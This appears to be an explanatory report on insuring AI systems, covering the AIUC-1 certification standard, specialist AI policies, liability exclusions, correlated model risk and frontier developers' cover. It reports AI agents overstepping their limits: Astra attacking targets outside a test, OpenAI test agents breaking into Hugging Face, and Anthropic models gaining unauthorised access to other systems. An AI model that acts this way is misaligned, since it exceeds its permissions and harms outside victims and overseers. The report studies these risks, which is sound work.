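Tests are also better at comparing precautions than at predicting losses. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The institute simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, so neither rate is a forecast, but the difference suggests that clear instructions reduce the risk.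 An insurer could require such instructions as a condition of cover without knowing the exact failure rate.

The approval instructions in OpenAI's office tests could be another condition. They cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3%. An insurer might therefore offer a larger discount for using them with Sol, the older model, but it would still need claims data to set the amount.

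### A film file and an AI file

Suppose a developer called Northfield wants insurance for Wren, a new general-purpose model. Northfield has published a system card, given an outside evaluator two weeks of access, and answered the underwriter's written questions. Such questions have some precedent. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

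The table compares Northfield's file with a film producer's. "Can be verified" means an expert with access could check the evidence, and "only attested" means the underwriter has to rely on someone's word.

| Film document | Nearest equivalent for Wren | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of title | Log of where the training data came from | Only attested, unless Northfield shows its contracts and receipts |
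| Copyright and title reports | Outside evaluator's capability tests | Can be verified by repeating them on the same version |
| Script clearance report | List of successful jailbreaks and how Northfield fixed them | Can be verified for the jailbreaks that testers found |
| Lawyer's opinion letter | Outside evaluator's opinion on whether the safeguards are sufficient | Only attested, though another expert could review the reasoning |
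| Signed application form | Answers to an assurance checklist | Only attested |
| Disclosure of refused licences and earlier claims | Record of incidents and failed tests | Only attested |
| Final cut of the film | Exact version of the model and its safeguards | Can be verified on the day of approval |
| Promise to report new problems | Promise to report changes to the model or safeguards | Only attested |
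| Releases from people who appear | None for strangers whom the model might harm | Not yet measured: nobody knows how many people are at risk |
| Insurer's records of claims on similar films | Frequency and cost of harm in ordinary use | Not yet measured |

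## What do insurers of AI systems already require?

Most insurers that sell AI coverage examine the product a business uses, such as a customer-service chatbot, rather than the general-purpose model inside it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up where Trout works, has published the most detailed requirements.

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026. It certifies and insures *AI agents*, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds as well as answering questions. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require companies to take certain precautions before they get a certificate.

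### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC calls its standard AIUC-1 and updates it every quarter. It attached the July 15, 2026 release to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That release has 51 requirements in six groups:

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Stop one customer's data from reaching another |
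| Security | 10 | Attack the agent with malicious instructions at least once a quarter |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful answers at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools in ways nobody authorised |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Document the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

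Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. A company whose agent issues refunds should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its actions. The company may also make a person approve each refund. At least every three months, outside testers try to make the agent exceed its authority.

The cap is especially useful to an underwriter. If the agent can refund at most $100 at a time and 50 times a day, refunds can't cost more than $5,000 a day, however often the agent fails. The limit partly avoids the problem of turning test scores into a loss estimate.

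AIUC treats several requirements as optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review and letting users stop the agent, so two certified agents can have quite different protections. The requirements also set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer who wants to know how often an agent failed its tests has to ask for the results.

### Who does the checking

AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps, then tests the agent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. An auditor then reviews the company's controls, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026), a compliance firm, announced on February 3, 2026 that it had become the first authorised auditor. Others have followed, including the British standards body BSI.

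Sensiba, another auditor, says auditors must examine the code, settings and logs of the working product. That is a much stronger check than the signed statement Travelers accepted from ICS.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes that AIUC has not published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

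Each certificate applies to a particular agent, and Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which agent to submit. A vendor could certify a chatbot that gives out opening hours and then sell a bank a different agent that moves money. The bank would have to check that the certificate covers the agent it is buying, with the same model, tools and access to data.

Changes to the underlying model cause a similar problem. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a bank should reassess its agent when the agent gets a new model version, new tools or wider permissions. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 twice within six months, so an agent built on it could need reassessment twice before its first annual audit expired. Under AIUC-1, someone at the vendor must approve a change of model, but AIUC might not test the new version until the next quarter.

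### What AIUC-1 leaves to the model's developer

AIUC-1 hardly covers the origin of training data. Under the standard, a company should document the protections it gets from the model's developer, such as an indemnity, to prevent copyright violations. AIUC mentions data provenance records only as an example of documents a company might keep under an optional requirement. An agent could therefore earn the certificate even if the developer had trained the model on pirated books.

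AIUC also relies on developers for the most serious safety risks. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it expects the developer's own test results as evidence. The company may also filter dangerous requests, but this is optional. A shop that uses a chatbot can't reasonably be expected to run its own biology tests. But if the developer's tests miss a dangerous capability, AIUC-1 does not require anyone else to look for it.

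Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. In the July release, documents are enough for both society requirements. The safety group is stricter because it requires outside tests for harmful answers, answers on subjects the agent should avoid, and other risks the customer has identified.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that tests of a model cannot show that a bank has set up its own agent safely. Tests of the bank's agent also cannot show that the model is safe in other uses. AIUC could find that a bank's chatbot never reveals an account number, and the same model could still help a criminal elsewhere write malicious software.

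### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and a platform on which businesses build agents that answer the phone. According to Mindgard, it was one of the companies that gave technical advice on AIUC-1. It later became the first to buy insurance based on the standard. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the policy on February 11, eight days after Schellman became an auditor.

ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn its certificate. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from leaked data and from *hallucinations*, false statements that an AI system makes up. A voice agent that quoted a customer the wrong price might lead to a claim.

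ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but it did not say how many tests the agents passed. Each category had about 417 tests on average. If the agents passed all 417 in one category, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate there would be about 0.7%, or one in 140. The evidence is probably weaker than that because many of the tests are variations on the same attack, as Mindgard explains.

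The announcement also leaves out the premium, the policy limit, the insurer and the auditor. The limit matters because businesses had built more than three million agents on the platform. A $1 million policy covering all of them would provide about 33 cents per agent. A small limit might still suit ElevenLabs if it mainly wanted to reassure customers, but it would give the insurer little reason to inspect the agents closely.

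Those customers do not automatically receive their own certificate. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer got a voice agent for property enquiries certified in four weeks.

In November 2025 Rajiv Dattani, another of AIUC's founders, said that test results should affect the price of insurance, so a company that failed to meet some requirements would pay more, much as a reckless driver does. He was speaking on The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, and the podcast's host has invested in AIUC. Insurers could also use test results in their pricing models in place of the claims records they lack, which might help them estimate how often an agent fails, though not what its failures would cost. Neither AIUC's submission nor ElevenLabs' announcement shows how any result changed a premium.

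Most businesses can still buy an uninsured AI agent, whereas a film distributor normally refuses an uninsured film. Neely writes that nobody can deploy an agent that nobody will insure, but this is not yet true. AIUC-1 is voluntary, and ElevenLabs' customers were already using its platform widely when the company announced the policy. Zeltser thinks the best reason for a vendor to get certified is that its customers have started asking for certification.

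### Does AIUC lose money when certified agents fail?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies taking money from the companies they rated. A vendor also chooses its own auditor, so an auditor known for quick, easy audits could win more business.

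AIUC's founders took Moody's as one of the models for their standard, according to TBPN Digest, and told The Cognitive Revolution how they planned to avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom. They say that AIUC, unlike a rating agency, loses money when a product it has approved causes losses.

How much AIUC loses depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC is a *managing general agent* rather than a licensed insurer. It designs policies, sets prices and accepts customers on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of AIUC's partners. AIUC earns a commission on each premium and may earn more if claims are low. Mindgard bases this on media reports it does not identify, so the details may be wrong. But TBPN Digest also says that traditional insurers back the policy, and according to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani,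 the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks.

Suppose customers pay $10 million in premiums. AIUC keeps 20%, plus a fifth of any profit that remains after claims. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentives would work:

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $10 million | $10 million |
| AIUC's basic commission | $2 million | $2 million |
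| Claims | $4 million | $12 million |
| AIUC's share of the profit | $0.8 million | None |
| AIUC's total income | $2.8 million | $2 million |
| Insurers' result | $3.2 million profit | $4 million loss |

In the bad year, AIUC earns $800,000 less than in the good year but still makes money, while the insurers do $7.2 million worse. Under this kind of contract, it is more accurate to say that AIUC earns less when certified agents fail. AIUC may not lose even that much if the agent is uninsured. A company can get certified without buying a policy, and if its agent then causes harm, no claim reduces AIUC's commission.

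AIUC's reply has some merit. After a few bad years, the insurers could stop working with AIUC, and it would lose all its future commissions. The rating agencies, by contrast, had no partner that paid when a AAA bond defaulted. But an insurer may take years to notice that AIUC's tests are too lenient, especially if the failures they miss are rare and expensive. HIH made a similar mistake when it relied on Flashpoint for information about the films it was insuring.

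The insurers could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor themselves and having their own engineers repeat a sample of the tests. AIUC supports competition from other certifiers, at least in principle. It disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board, recommended that banks be free to use other standards, and warned that relying on a few testing firms could create false confidence.

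### Insurance for poor performance

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 under the name aiSure. An AI vendor promises customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers the cost if the product falls short. Companies can also insure systems they have built for themselves.

Suppose a software company promises an online shop that its system will catch at least 90% of fraudulent orders by value. Over the year, criminals place $2 million of fraudulent orders, but the system catches only 84% of them. The payment would work like this:

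- At the promised 90%, the shop would have lost $200,000.
- At 84%, it loses $320,000.
- The software company owes the shop the difference of $120,000.
- If its policy has a $20,000 deductible, the insurer pays $100,000.

The shop doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the two companies have agreed in advance how to calculate the loss. Munich Re can therefore concentrate on how likely the system is to fall below 90%. It examines the model and its past performance before agreeing to insure it. If the system usually catches between 88% and 94%, a promise of 90% would be expensive to insure, and the company might promise 85% instead.

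This works only when someone can measure the system's performance. A shop eventually finds out which orders were fraudulent, but nobody can easily score a general-purpose chatbot on everything people might ask it. A chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time could also meet its target and still make one false accusation that leads to a lawsuit.

Armilla, a Canadian company that began selling AI liability insurance through Lloyd's in 2025, uses a similar trigger for lawsuits. It assesses a model before insuring it and covers claims that arise when the model performs worse than expected. For instance, it might cover a chatbot whose accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that had always been 85% accurate might cause as many complaints without triggering coverage, because its performance would not have dropped.

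### Other AI policies

Other insurers start from the type of claim or customer. Testudo, a start-up that also works through Lloyd's, studies lawsuits over generative AI to estimate what they might cost a business that uses the technology. The lawsuits give it some evidence from real disputes, but most are recent and courts have not yet decided many of them.

In 2024 AXA XL began offering an addition to its cyber policies for businesses that develop their own generative AI. It covers data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, as well as some regulatory violations and infringements of usage rights. The coverage for usage rights could matter to a company that trains a model on data it had no right to use, so an underwriter has a reason to ask where the training data came from.

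Besides its media policy, CFC has added affirmative AI wording to its cyber, professional liability and technology E&O policies, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The wording makes it clearer that the insurer will pay, but does not by itself require customers to test anything.

Newer products focus on agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported that Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized businesses covers situations that ordinary cyber and general liability policies leave out. A month earlier, Harbor, a San Francisco company, launched with $10 million to address AI agent risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026).

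| Product | What it pays for | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 policy | Losses from false statements or leaked data | Companies whose agents have not passed certification |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | Companies that cannot measure how well their system performs |
| Armilla | Claims after a model performs worse than expected | Companies whose models Armilla considers too likely to get worse |
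| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Businesses outside the United States, at least at first |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, some regulatory violations and infringements of usage rights | Companies without an AXA XL cyber policy |
| CFC | Covered claims in which AI played a part | Companies without one of CFC's policies |
| Cowbell | Agent losses that ordinary policies leave out | Large companies |

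### The July 2026 report

In July 2026 AIUC published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover AI agents. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and experts from insurers, brokers, universities and research groups. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists a report with the same title and main argument among its own publications, and this appears to be the same study.

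As Rosanes explains, the report estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not written with agents in mind. These include cyber insurance, general liability insurance, and policies that protect a company's directors. Such silent cover can lead to disputes. If an agent emails a hotel's guest list to a stranger, the hotel may blame the agent's developer, and the developer may reply that the hotel gave the agent too much access. Each company's insurer could then argue that the other insurer should pay.

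Rosanes illustrates the problem with three real cases, though none involves an agent that acted on its own:

- Criminals used fake video of senior executives to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. The AI belonged to the criminals, so certifying Arup's own systems would not have stopped them.
- Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million. It alleges that Google's AI search summaries published false claims about it.
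- A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the wrong information about a discounted fare. The award was only about C$800.

The report warns that agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, and that many agents depend on the same few models. But it argues that insurers could offer affirmative cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry works together. Its plan has eight components: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims management. AIUC already sells several of these, so it would benefit if insurers accepted the plan. The report treats separately the worst disasters that frontier AI might cause, which may need a government backstop.

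In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn how patients had been injured. AI insurers don't have enough claims to do the same yet. AIUC suggested to the Financial Stability Board that banks use common categories to record incidents and near misses, such as an unauthorised payment that a transaction cap blocked. Near misses are probably much more common than claims, so insurers could learn from them sooner.

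### Do certified agents cause less harm?

Neither AIUC's submission nor ElevenLabs' announcement gives figures on losses from certified agents. The ElevenLabs policy was less than ten months old in December 2026, so it would be too early to judge the losses even if AIUC published every claim.

Measuring certification's effect on claims will take a lot of agents. If 2% of uncertified agents lead to a claim each year and certification halves that rate, a researcher would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The two groups would also have to be otherwise similar, but the first companies to certify their agents may be unusually careful, like the firms that paid for boiler inspections in Victorian Britain.

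AIUC could produce some evidence sooner by publishing how often agents fail its tests before and after the company fixes the problems. A large drop in failures would show that certification changes the product, though not that it prevents claims. It would also be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. None of the seven products in the table requires a developer to show an insurer a general-purpose model before releasing it.

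## Can insurers cover the companies that build the most capable models?

Insurers can cover a small part of what a frontier developer might owe after a serious accident. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from the ordinary policies of businesses that buy these companies' models.

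### Exclusions that insurers may or may not use

Most American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures someone, damages property or commits a "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. These policies traditionally did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The examples in the table are invented.

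| ISO form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work | A ladder with an AI-generated design collapses |

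An insurer that added only CG 40 48 would still cover the restaurant if the customer fell ill.

The wording leaves plenty of room for argument. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ISO's definition includes any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". Lyons describes a camera system on a production line that lets through thousands of defective products. Few engineers would call such a system generative, but an insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under that wording, a policyholder might lose cover because of an accusation, even if nobody had used AI.

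American insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators before using it in standard policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by the technology news site The Information, which found that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer still decides whether to add it to a customer's policy. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to use the exclusion it had filed. One insurer can also file many requests, through different subsidiaries and in different states, so the 80% figure does not measure how many businesses have lost cover. Neither CSIS nor Jergler says how many policies now contain an exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler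 that the rise in filings probably meant insurers would start using the exclusions soon.

CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a policy for employment disputes isn't meant to pay for a patent claim. A business lacks coverage for a risk only when all eight policies exclude it. That is true of some AI risks, but an employment practices policy can still cover a company whose hiring software discriminates.

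Exclusions could lead to more safety checks. When a policy covers AI only by not excluding it, the insurer has usually asked nothing about AI. Lyons compares the change to "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and began selling separate ones. A business that discovers an AI exclusion may likewise buy a specialist policy and accept the tests it requires, although CSIS says these policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. The business could also go uninsured. CSIS argues that an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited for many businesses, but this is true only if customers or lenders refuse to deal with uninsured businesses, or the law requires insurance.

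### Berliner's nine tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk:

| Test | What the insurer asks |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance, outside the customer's control? |
| Maximum possible loss | Could one event cost more than the insurer can pay? |
| Average loss | How much does a typical claim cost? |
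| Loss frequency | How often do claims occur? |
| Information asymmetry | Does the customer know much more about the risk than the insurer does? |
| Adequate premium | Is there a price that covers the claims and that customers will pay? |
| Coverage limits | Can the insurer offer enough cover to be useful? |
| Public policy | Would the cover conflict with society's values, for example by rewarding harmful conduct? |
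| Legality | Does the law allow the cover? |

The Geneva Association applied these tests to generative AI in October 2025. It gave a red mark, meaning a clear failure, on three tests, a yellow mark on five and a green mark on one. Two of the failures were maximum possible loss and information asymmetry. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one part of its paper and average loss in another. The discrepancy affects what evidence would help most, because a count of incidents would improve estimates of frequency, while estimating average loss also requires records of what each incident cost.

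An insurer would price a chatbot's mistake, a criminal's fraud and a dispute over pirated books separately because they have little in common, just as it prices a kitchen fire separately from a refinery fire. CSIS groups such losses together to show that AI has no stable average loss. Its four examples, which it attributes to AI generating false content, range from the C$812 award against Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, with the Arup fraud and the undecided claim against Google in between. Each category has few past claims, but the uncertainty within it is probably much smaller than that range suggests.

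The evidence on information asymmetry is stronger. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's market in 2025 and found that most of their answers were based on opinion, because insurers collected little data about how customers used AI.

Enough companies seem to want insurance for AI risks. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, and more than 90% wanted this cover. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. On a policy that costs $50,000 a year, 10% is $5,000. That would be too little if the insurer expected AI to add $8,000 a year in claims.

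### A thousand policies and one fault

An insurer can know the average loss exactly and still be ruined if the losses arrive together. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies to businesses that use AI, and each business has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. The expected total is:

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million

The *standard deviation* measures how widely the yearly total varies around that average. If the losses are independent, it is:

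$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3 million

The insurer would then have more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and every loss comes from a single fault in it, the standard deviation is:

$1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $100 million

The insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion to be sure it can pay its customers.

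Suppose investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk. If losses are independent, the insurer might add $10 million from investors to the $10 million it collects for expected claims. This costs $500,000 a year, or $500 a policy, so each customer pays about $10,500 before expenses. If one shared fault causes all the losses, the insurer needs almost $1 billion from investors. Each customer then pays nearly $60,000 for the same 1% risk, and many would go without insurance.

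Selling more policies makes an insurer's total losses more predictable only when the losses are independent. With 100,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from about 31% of the expected total loss to 3%. If all the customers depend on one model, the standard deviation stays at roughly ten times the expected total no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes, since businesses use different models and give them different powers. A fault that costs one company $1 million might only annoy another company's customers. But even if only a tenth of each business's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is independent, the standard deviation is still about $31 million, ten times as high as with no shared fault. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed computers at many companies, showed that one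 fault in widely used software can hit many businesses at once.

An insurer that covers a developer cannot lose more than the limit on that policy, even if one fault leads to a thousand lawsuits. But there are too few frontier developers to spread the risk. If the insurer sold $300 million policies to five developers, each with a 2% chance a year of a claim for the full amount, it would expect to pay $30 million a year in claims. One such claim would equal ten years of expected claims. If the insurer also covered businesses that used a developer's model, a fault in the model could lead to claims on their policies too.

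### How the developers pay for their own risks

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Semafor noted that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors. The cover may have changed since these reports, but even $300 million would pay only a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's.

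Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model developers. Capacity is the money that insurers are willing to risk on one kind of loss. CSIS estimates that the cover available to frontier developers is about a tenth of their possible legal costs.

Developers can also *self-insure* by setting aside their own money for claims. EconoFact, an economics website, reports that some AI companies have considered using investors' money this way. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have looked into *captives*, insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the parent company still bears the whole loss. A captive would also be a poor check on releases, because its owner could overrule any underwriter who objected.

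Self-insurance does have the safety advantage of avoiding moral hazard, provided the developer can afford to pay for its own accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's share-offering prospectus that the company has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could therefore pay a $10 billion judgment, although it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It would be unable to pay only for much larger disasters, which insurers can't cover either.

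### Who pays when a customer loses money

Developers also use contracts to pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose an estate agency pays OpenAI $60,000 a year, and a fault in the model costs the agency $2 million. The agency can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, and if its own insurer has added an AI exclusion, it may have to bear the remaining $1.94 million itself.

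These caps don't bind people outside the contract. A pedestrian hurt because of an AI system's mistake never agreed to OpenAI's terms and could sue for full damages, though proving OpenAI was responsible might be difficult.

Copyright is often an exception, since the major developers promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. If one fault led to lawsuits against 1,000 customers with such an indemnity, and each case cost $500,000, Anthropic would bear a correlated loss of $500 million.

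### Anthropic's warning to shareholders

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

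Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over omissions. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Sellers also reports firmer evidence from the prospectus: Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement, and insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

Anthropic also warned that it might delay or restrict a model that needed more safety testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. An insurer could strengthen the case for a delay by refusing to cover the model until the testing is done. But a company that already expects to pay most of the cost of a disaster itself can ignore that refusal more easily than an independent film producer can.

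### Which policy would pay for a break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four Anthropic models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one reached an individual's personal information.

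OpenAI's policies are not public, so nobody outside the company and its insurers can say for certain whether they cover the Hugging Face break-in. The usual types of policy would each raise a different problem:

| Policy | Why it might pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's cyber policy | It covers investigating an attack and repairing the damage | The policy may exclude AI, or the costs may exceed its limit |
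| The developer's cyber policy | It may cover claims by outsiders over a security failure | Insurers usually have attacks on the policyholder in mind, not attacks by its own software |
| The developer's technology E&O policy | It covers mistakes in the developer's products and services | An internal test may not count as a service, and the victim may not be a customer |
| The developer's general liability policy | It covers some damage to other people's property | Many policies do not treat data as property, and the insurer may have excluded AI |
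| The developer's directors' and officers' policy | Shareholders may accuse the directors of ignoring the risk | It usually doesn't pay what the company owes the victim |

If the victim's insurer pays first, it can try to recover the money from the developer, much as Chubb's subsidiary sued CoWorx's suppliers. The developer's insurers might then argue with one another over which policy applies.

If a state sues, an insurer may pay for lawyers but refuse to pay fines, which many policies exclude. California law also bars insurers from paying for losses that a policyholder caused wilfully. California alleges that the attack was foreseeable, which is a much weaker claim than alleging that OpenAI wanted it to happen. Liability insurance exists largely to pay for foreseeable accidents caused by carelessness, such as those caused by careless drivers.

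An insurer might still call the break-in deliberate because the agents appeared to choose it. A court would probably ask what OpenAI's staff knew and intended, since the software isn't a policyholder. If OpenAI bought new insurance in August, the insurer would probably exclude claims over the July attack because the staff already knew about it.

The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic all happened during testing. Film E&O insurance is useful because most of the harm it covers can't occur until an audience sees the film. An AI model can cause harm before its developer has decided whether to release it, so an underwriter who waited for the finished safety file would be too late. An insurer would have to set conditions for the tests themselves, such as keeping the model away from the internet.

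### Are the fears exaggerated?

Law professors Kenneth Abraham, who co-wrote the critique of the regulation thesis, and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated. The evidence on exclusions gives their argument some support, because an insurer that has filed for an exclusion may not have used it.

A risk can fail one of Berliner's tests and still be insurable. The maximum possible loss from a lorry accident is enormous, because the lorry could hit a fuel depot, but insurers cover lorries by setting a policy limit. Cyber insurers paid many claims despite poor data and weak checks. Insurers can also limit how many of their customers depend on the same model.

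These arguments are convincing for a shop's chatbot, where a $1 million policy might cover almost any likely claim. For a frontier developer, the same methods leave a much larger part of the risk uninsured. A $300 million limit makes the developer's policy safe to sell, but it gives the insurer less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost much more.

Suppose a wealthy developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and its insurer would pay the first $300 million. The expected loss is $300,000 a year for the insurer and $9.7 million for the developer. A $2 million safety test that halved the risk would save the developer $4.85 million a year and the insurer only $150,000. A well-informed developer would therefore pay for the test without being told to. If the developer was overconfident or in a hurry to release the model, the insurer might notice a danger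 the developer had dismissed, but it would have little reason to spend more than $150,000 looking for it.

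## Would a law have to require insurance before deployment?

A law would probably have to require insurance for a frontier developer that offers its model directly to the public. Business customers can insist that a small AI supplier buy insurance, but nobody is well placed to turn away an uninsured chatbot from a company like OpenAI. A law could block the release of an uninsured model. How much this would improve safety depends mostly on how large a policy the law requires and which insurers may sell it.

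### Who could refuse an uninsured model?

In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly every major oil port turns away ships that have no cover for spills and collisions, so most of the world's tankers stopped taking Iranian cargoes, and the country's exports plummeted. CSIS uses the episode to show how much power insurance can have, but that power depended on the ports' ability to turn ships away.

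Several kinds of company that an AI developer deals with might require insurance, as ports do of ships. The table lists their typical demands, though individual contracts vary.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it usually asks for now | How a frontier developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Proof of ordinary liability or cyber insurance, and occasionally an AI certificate | Sell to consumers, or lose the few customers who insist |
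| Cloud hosts | Payment and obedience to rules on acceptable use | Build its own data centres or change host |
| App stores | A review of the app's content, privacy and payments | Offer the model on a website |
| Lenders | Insurance on the buildings and equipment that secure the loan | Raise money by selling shares |
| Investors | Financial information, and often insurance for the directors | Choose other investors |

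Business customers are the closest equivalent to film distributors. CSIS calls it "utterly routine" for them to refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. But an ordinary policy often satisfies them, and its insurer may never have looked at the AI model. Customers also need an alternative supplier before they can refuse an uninsured one. A hospital choosing between twenty scheduling agents can drop one that lacks insurance, but a bank that wants one of the most capable general-purpose models has only a few sellers to choose from, and they all have trouble getting enough cover.

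A cloud host could stop a frontier model quickly, because the model can't run without a large data centre. But Google and Meta own their data centres, and Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic. A host that demanded insurance would risk its own revenue. It also has less to fear than a film distributor, since a court is less likely to hold it liable for what a customer's model does.

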